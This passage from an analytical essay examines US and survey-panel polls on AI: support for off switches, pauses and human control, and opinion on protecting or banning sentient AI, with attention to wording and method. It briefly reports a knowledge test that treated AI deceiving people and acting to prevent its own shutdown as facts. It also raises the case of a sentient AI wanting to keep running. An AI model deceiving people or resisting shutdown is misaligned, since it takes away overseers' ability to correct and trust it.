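Many of these polls come from organisations that campaign for limits on AI. The AI Policy Institute's press release for the September 2023 poll, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, states an aim to "pressure lawmakers to take action".

Sponsorship cannot easily explain the general direction of opinion, because news organisations and university researchers find the same thing. The Associated Press and NORC found about as much support for human control as the AI Policy Institute did, using a better sample and a different kind of question. Campaigners also do not always report the highest numbers. YouGov's own polls in the summer of 2023 found 56% to 58% support for a pause, compared with 49% in the AI Policy Institute's poll, although the words "legally enforced" in the institute's question probably put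 some people off.

Sponsors have more influence over which number becomes the headline. The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superhuman AI if it were safe. Mandatory standards were the most popular option in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, but the institute advocates similar standards and chose how the poll described them. The finding that voters prefer standards to a ban would be stronger if an organisation that favoured a ban or opposed regulation had written the options and got the same result.

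### Control at no stated cost

The 86% figure measures support for having a guaranteed off switch, but it is only weak evidence of support for any particular way of providing one. The question did not mention how the switch would work or what anyone would give up to have it. The AI Policy Institute's report describes several possible mechanisms, including controls on the specialised chips that AI needs, cutting off access to a particular system, and shutting off power to a data centre. These would burden different people in different ways, and researchers still regard reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem.

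Some other questions in the same poll included opponents' arguments about slower innovation or foreign competition. In response, 65% supported a formal safety review before companies release advanced models, and 59% supported government testing of them. After reading that China might carry on without restrictions, 55% supported agreeing safety standards with other countries and 26% opposed it. Support was well below the 82% to 86% for the statements that mentioned no drawbacks, though part of the difference must come from the policies themselves.

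*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a Fox News poll of registered voters, 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Because the choice included competition with China, this result answers the objection better than the off-switch question can. The answer is still incomplete, because losing ground to China would harm the country in a way that a respondent may not feel personally.

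Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey rated possible benefits and risks of superhuman AI before giving their overall position. Of those surveyed, 67% called solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to develop it, and 66% called AI becoming impossible to control a good reason not to. Many people evidently accepted both reasons, and most still wanted to wait. None of these questions covered how long a delay people would tolerate, or whether they would accept one that held up a treatment they needed.

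### How much thought lies behind the answers?

Many respondents may have first considered smarter-than-human AI when a pollster asked about it, and their estimates of the danger look unsettled. AI Impacts lists two 2023 polls that asked Americans for the chance that AI would cause human extinction within roughly a century. The median answer was 1% in a poll by Public First, which offered six options, and 15% in one by Rethink Priorities. People with considered views would not give such different answers because of the form of the question.

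AI does not seem to be a priority for many voters either. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) described a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. When pollsters make voters choose between worries, voters tend to pick economic disruption over loss of human control, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*.

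The title of Jain's piece claims more than the numbers support. A voter can believe that AI is dangerous and still put the cost of living first, especially if the danger seems distant or no candidate offers to reduce it. The issue's low priority suggests that politicians could ignore these opinions without losing many votes, but it doesn't show that the opinions are insincere.

Bryson Gillette tested people's knowledge of AI with 16 questions about what it can already do. Of the highest scorers, 72% wanted superhuman AI delayed until it is proven safe or never created, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. This suggests that support for caution doesn't come mainly from ignorance, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the test partly measured worry. Its correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, and people who believe those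 things have reason to want more caution.

Other measures of familiarity in the same survey showed the opposite pattern. People who used AI daily or called their own knowledge advanced were more open to unrestricted development. They may understand the benefits better or overrate what they know. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), based on a survey of 5,154 US adults in July and August 2026, concluded that using AI seems to raise people's confidence faster than their knowledge.

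## Do people want to protect sentient AI, control it, or prevent it?

Large majorities in the 2023 AIMS supplement supported both protecting sentient AI and banning its development. The Sentience Institute reported that 68% of respondents with an opinion agreed that if a large language model became able to suffer, "we must ensure we don't cause unnecessary suffering". Anthis and colleagues found that 69.5% in the same survey supported a global ban on developing sentient AI.

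The two answers are compatible because one is about how to treat a sentient AI that exists and the other is about whether anyone should create it. Similarly, a person can oppose breeding dogs that struggle to breathe and still want vets to treat the ones already born. But the percentages alone don't show that respondents think this way. The two majorities could consist partly of different people, and people could support the ban for reasons unrelated to an AI's welfare.

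### How many people would ban sentient AI?

AIMS asks how far people agree with the statement "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs."

| Survey | Support, of those with an opinion |
|---|---|
| Main survey, late 2021 | 57.7% |
| Main survey, spring 2023 | 61.5% |
| Supplement, May to July 2023 | 69.5% |
| Main survey, late 2024 | 66% |
| Prolific sample, late 2024 | 57% |

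Forecasters had predicted only 24.4%, according to Anthis and colleagues. They were more than 30 points too low.

In 2023 the Sentience Institute announced that support for such bans had risen significantly since 2021, but the later paper by Anthis and colleagues gives weaker evidence. Support rose from 57.7% to 61.5%, with a *p*-value of 0.046, meaning that if opinion had not changed, a difference at least this large would appear by chance 4.6% of the time. After the researchers corrected for the number of items they had compared, the *p*-value was about 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The evidence for a rise by 2024 is stronger, because support was then 66%, and the increase of about 8 points since 2021 is roughly twice the margin of error for comparing two waves.

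The supplement's 69.5% is harder to read as part of a trend, because it is 8 points above the main survey's result for the same statement a few weeks earlier. The main survey deals mostly with the treatment of sentient AIs, whereas the supplement dealt largely with risk and safety. Pauketat and colleagues designed it partly to compare those two contexts. The supplement's questions about extinction and loss of control may have made a ban seem more attractive.

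### Why a government ban was less popular

Dreksler and colleagues found much less support for a ban in May 2024, when 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience and 41% disagreed. The AIMS figure later that year was 35 points higher, but much of this gap comes from differences in method.

The sample explains some of the difference between the surveys, since Dreksler and colleagues also used Prolific, where support in AIMS was 9 points lower. The answer options explain more of it, because 28% of people in the Dreksler survey neither agreed nor disagreed or said they didn't know. Leaving out this group, as AIMS does with people who have no opinion, raises support for the government ban from 31% to 43% (31 of the remaining 72).

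That leaves a gap of 14 points between two Prolific samples. Unlike AIMS, the survey offered a neutral option, and some people who chose it might otherwise have leaned towards a ban. If all of them had, support would have reached 59%, just above the AIMS figure. The answer options could therefore explain the entire remaining gap only if nearly all of these people had leaned towards a ban, which seems unlikely.

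Wording probably matters too. The AIMS statement doesn't specify who would impose the ban, while Dreksler and colleagues named governments. When they asked instead whether developers should never choose to build such systems, the result reversed, with 41% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. About 410 people rated each statement, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the 10-point difference in agreement. Some people apparently want nobody to build these systems but don't want a government to forbid it. Lower trust in governments is a possible reason. The Sentience Institute reported that respondents to the AIMS supplement trusted governments less than they trusted AI companies, engineers or the technology itself.

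"Subjective experience" may also sound less alarming than "sentience", which people know from films about rebellious robots. The phrase may have led some respondents to picture a machine that sees but feels nothing, giving them less reason to want a ban.

### Human control and legal personhood in one poll

In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked the same 1,004 likely voters about human control of AI and legal personhood for AI. The table compares their answers with answers to two statements on child safety.

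| Statement, shortened | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Not sure | Somewhat disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity must remain in control of AI | 67% | 16% | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| AI must not get legal personhood or be designed to deserve it | 59% | 11% | 17% | 4% | 9% |
| Companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI | 66% | 11% | 13% | 2% | 8% |
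| AI companies should not be allowed to stunt children's growth | 64% | 12% | 12% | 3% | 8% |

83% agreed with the statement on control and 70% with the one on personhood. The second figure is difficult to interpret because the personhood statement is double-barrelled, meaning that it combines two claims. One is that the law must not make AI systems persons, and the other is that nobody should design an AI that would deserve to be one. Someone who would grant personhood to a deserving AI, but would prefer that companies never build it, accepts only the second claim and cannot answer accurately. The claims would also conflict if a company built such an AI anyway, because the law would then have to deny personhood to an AI that deserved it.

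Earlier questions may have influenced responses to the personhood statement. In one forced choice, 73% preferred a statement that included the line "AI systems should not get legal rights like people". That statement also promised people strong rights over their data, and the alternative argued for light regulation without mentioning rights for AI. The 73% is therefore weak evidence of views on AI rights, but respondents had read the case against such rights, as part of a package about human freedom, before they reached the personhood statement.

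The child-safety answers give a rough measure of careless responding. Some of the 8% of voters whose answers strongly favoured letting companies exploit children probably misread "must not" or clicked without reading. Strong disagreement was between 1% and 4% for the opening statements on human control, but between 6% and 10% from the third group of statements onwards, which would fit people getting tired. The pollster weighted respondents by whether they passed attention checks, but this evidently did not remove the problem.

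The 9% who strongly disagreed on personhood are therefore barely distinguishable from this background level, and firm support for AI personhood may be very rare among these voters. More voters were unsure about the personhood statement (17%, compared with 12% or 13% for the statements about children). Careless respondents can also click "strongly agree", so the 70% is no more exact than the 9%.

### How many people hold both views?

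The February poll's published totals don't include the number who agreed with both the control statement and the personhood statement, but they do set a minimum. Of every 100 respondents, 17 did not agree that humanity must remain in control. Even if all 17 agreed with the personhood statement, the other 53 of the 70 who agreed with it must also have agreed about control. In general, if shares *a* and *b* of the same sample hold two views, then:

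*a* + *b* − 100% ≤ share holding both ≤ the smaller of *a* and *b*

When the shares of people holding two views add up to less than 100%, it is possible that no one holds both. In this poll, between 53% and 70% of voters both wanted human control and rejected AI personhood.

The same calculation is much less informative for the main AIMS survey of 2023, in which 37.7% supported legal rights for sentient AIs and 61.5% supported a ban on developing them. Those figures add up to 99.2%, so the share who supported both could be anywhere from zero to 37.7%.

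AIMS percentages exclude respondents with no opinion, who may differ from one statement to the next, so overlaps should also be calculated from shares of all respondents. If 17% had no opinion on each statement, as on the 2021 treatment statements, the 68% who would avoid causing a language model to suffer and the 69.5% who would ban sentient AI become about 56% and 58% of all respondents. At least 14% of respondents must then hold both views, compared with 37.5% if everyone had an opinion. The minimum falls to zero if about 27% had no opinion on each statement.

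Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, could account for part of any overlap. The Sentience Institute reported that 71% agreed with the supplement's statement supporting government regulation that slows AI, and 37% agreed with its statement opposing such regulation. These figures total 108%, so if the same people had opinions on both statements, at least 8% of them agreed with both.

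The Sentience Institute has put the AIMS data online, so a researcher could count how many supporters of a ban also want protections. Its reports instead give correlations, which show whether people who score high on one attitude tend to score high on another.

### Do people who fear AI care less about it?

AIMS combines support for bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids into an index of caution. In 2021, Pauketat and colleagues found that people who saw AI as more threatening were more likely to support these bans and to agree that AIs should be subservient to humans. Scores on the caution index were not correlated with moral consideration for sentient AIs.

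In the 2023 supplement, by contrast, people who saw more danger in AI and supported the bans tended to be less concerned about how AIs are treated, to trust AI less and to perceive less mind in it. Pauketat and colleagues concluded that more caution went with less moral consideration in every wave of AIMS, but the evidence for 2021 is thin. More cautious respondents that year expected the welfare of sentient AIs to matter less as a future social issue and saw less future need for advocacy, but they were not less concerned about how such AIs should be treated.

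A change in wording may explain some of the difference. The 2021 treatment statements were about sentient AIs, but most of them appeared in the supplement without the word "sentient". Someone who fears AI might see no reason to respect an ordinary chatbot but still think it wrong to torture a machine that can feel. The wording can't be the full explanation, because people who saw more risk were also less supportive of a bill of rights explicitly for sentient AIs.

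The Prolific users in the 2024 comparison felt less threatened than the usual sample, but they also expressed less moral concern. If fear reduced moral concern, less fearful groups would tend to show more concern, but the two samples differ in too many ways to settle the question. Pauketat and colleagues call for experiments. Researchers could, for instance, show randomly chosen respondents a warning about AI risk and then measure whether their concern for sentient AI falls.

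### Why do people support a ban?

There is a serious argument for banning sentient AI for the AI's own sake. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that could give machines experiences, because it risks creating new forms of suffering. The AIMS researchers, Pauketat and colleagues, similarly classed the ban among policies that people might support "to benefit sentient AIs".

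If most supporters saw the ban that way, people with more concern for sentient AIs should have been more likely to support it, but in 2021 they were not. This is stronger evidence given acquiescence, because a habit of agreeing with survey statements would have raised scores on both indices and created a positive correlation even where none existed. Some people may have supported the bans out of concern for AI and others out of hostility to it, with the two groups cancelling out. But Pauketat and colleagues also found more support for banning sentient AI than for banning the use of sentient AIs as workers without their consent. Someone mainly worried about mistreatment would presumably want both bans, unless the idea of a machine's "consent" made no sense to them.

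The evidence that people want to protect themselves is stronger. Dreksler and colleagues found that 59% of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Only 17% of researchers said that developers should never build such AI, compared with 41% of the public, and 66% of researchers opposed a government ban. The two groups broadly agreed on how to treat such an AI if it existed and differed mainly on danger and prevention, which suggests that support for a ban has more to do with fear than with sympathy. But researchers' careers also give them a reason to oppose a ban, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

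In *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) also studied how perceived risk and trust relate to support for stronger and weaker rules on AI, using the 2023 supplement. Caution correlated with more perceived risk and less trust in AI, as expected if risk and trust drive support for stricter rules. Sympathy could still be a motive, because someone can distrust AI companies out of concern that they might mistreat a sentient system.

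Support for banning sentient AI could also reflect a wider unease. In the supplement, 71% supported a global ban on AI-enhanced humans and 72% supported one on robot-human hybrids, almost the same as for sentient AI, though neither ban has much to do with sparing a machine from suffering. Fewer supported banning AI smarter than humans (63%) or the data centres large enough to train it (64%). Respondents therefore objected somewhat more to technologies that blur the line between people and machines than to other powerful technologies. This fits the Sentience Institute's suggestion that people may be defending faculties they regard as distinctively human. The institute also suggests general precaution, fear of losing control and a preference for keeping things as they are as possible explanations.

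These motives are hard to separate because few poll questions specify whom a policy is meant to protect. In the Dreksler survey, 85% of the public wanted developers to start adding safeguards now, but the statement didn't specify whether these would prevent harm to people or to AI systems. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't distinguish concern for humans from concern for AI or from general caution. The available evidence suggests that danger to people and unease about human-like machines are more common reasons for supporting a ban than concern for the AI itself. A pollster could test this by asking supporters of a ban why they want one.

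### Would people keep control of a sentient AI?

The AIMS statement "Robots/AIs should be subservient to humans" drew on an essay by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who compared the proper role of robots to that of slaves. Most respondents agreed with the statement in 2021. In the 2023 supplement, Pauketat and colleagues found that agreement was not clearly related to perceived risk or to how much people cared about the treatment of AIs.

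This is some evidence that people can be concerned for AI and still want to control it, but the statement doesn't specify that the AI is sentient. Subservience is also a stronger demand than control, since someone can be controlled without being made a servant.

Anthis and colleagues reported that in 2023, 45.2% of AIMS respondents with an opinion agreed that it is wrong to reprogram sentient AIs without their consent. The scale has no midpoint, so the other 54.8% disagreed at least slightly, and a small majority would apparently allow such reprogramming. In the Dreksler survey, a third of the public thought that an AI with subjective experience should act freely, outside the control of others. Someone could reject that much freedom and still want limits on what the AI's controllers may do.

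The statements about control with the most support do not mention sentience. These include the call for an off switch, which 86% supported in June 2026, and the statement that humanity must remain in control, which 83% agreed with in February. In the February poll, 78% also agreed that AI "should not claim experiences it does not have", but that statement does not address how to treat an AI that does have experiences.

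None of these polls included a question about whether people should be able to shut down a sentient AI that wants to keep running. Such a question would have to specify whether the AI could be restarted, because someone might accept pausing a sentient AI for a safety check but object to deleting it.
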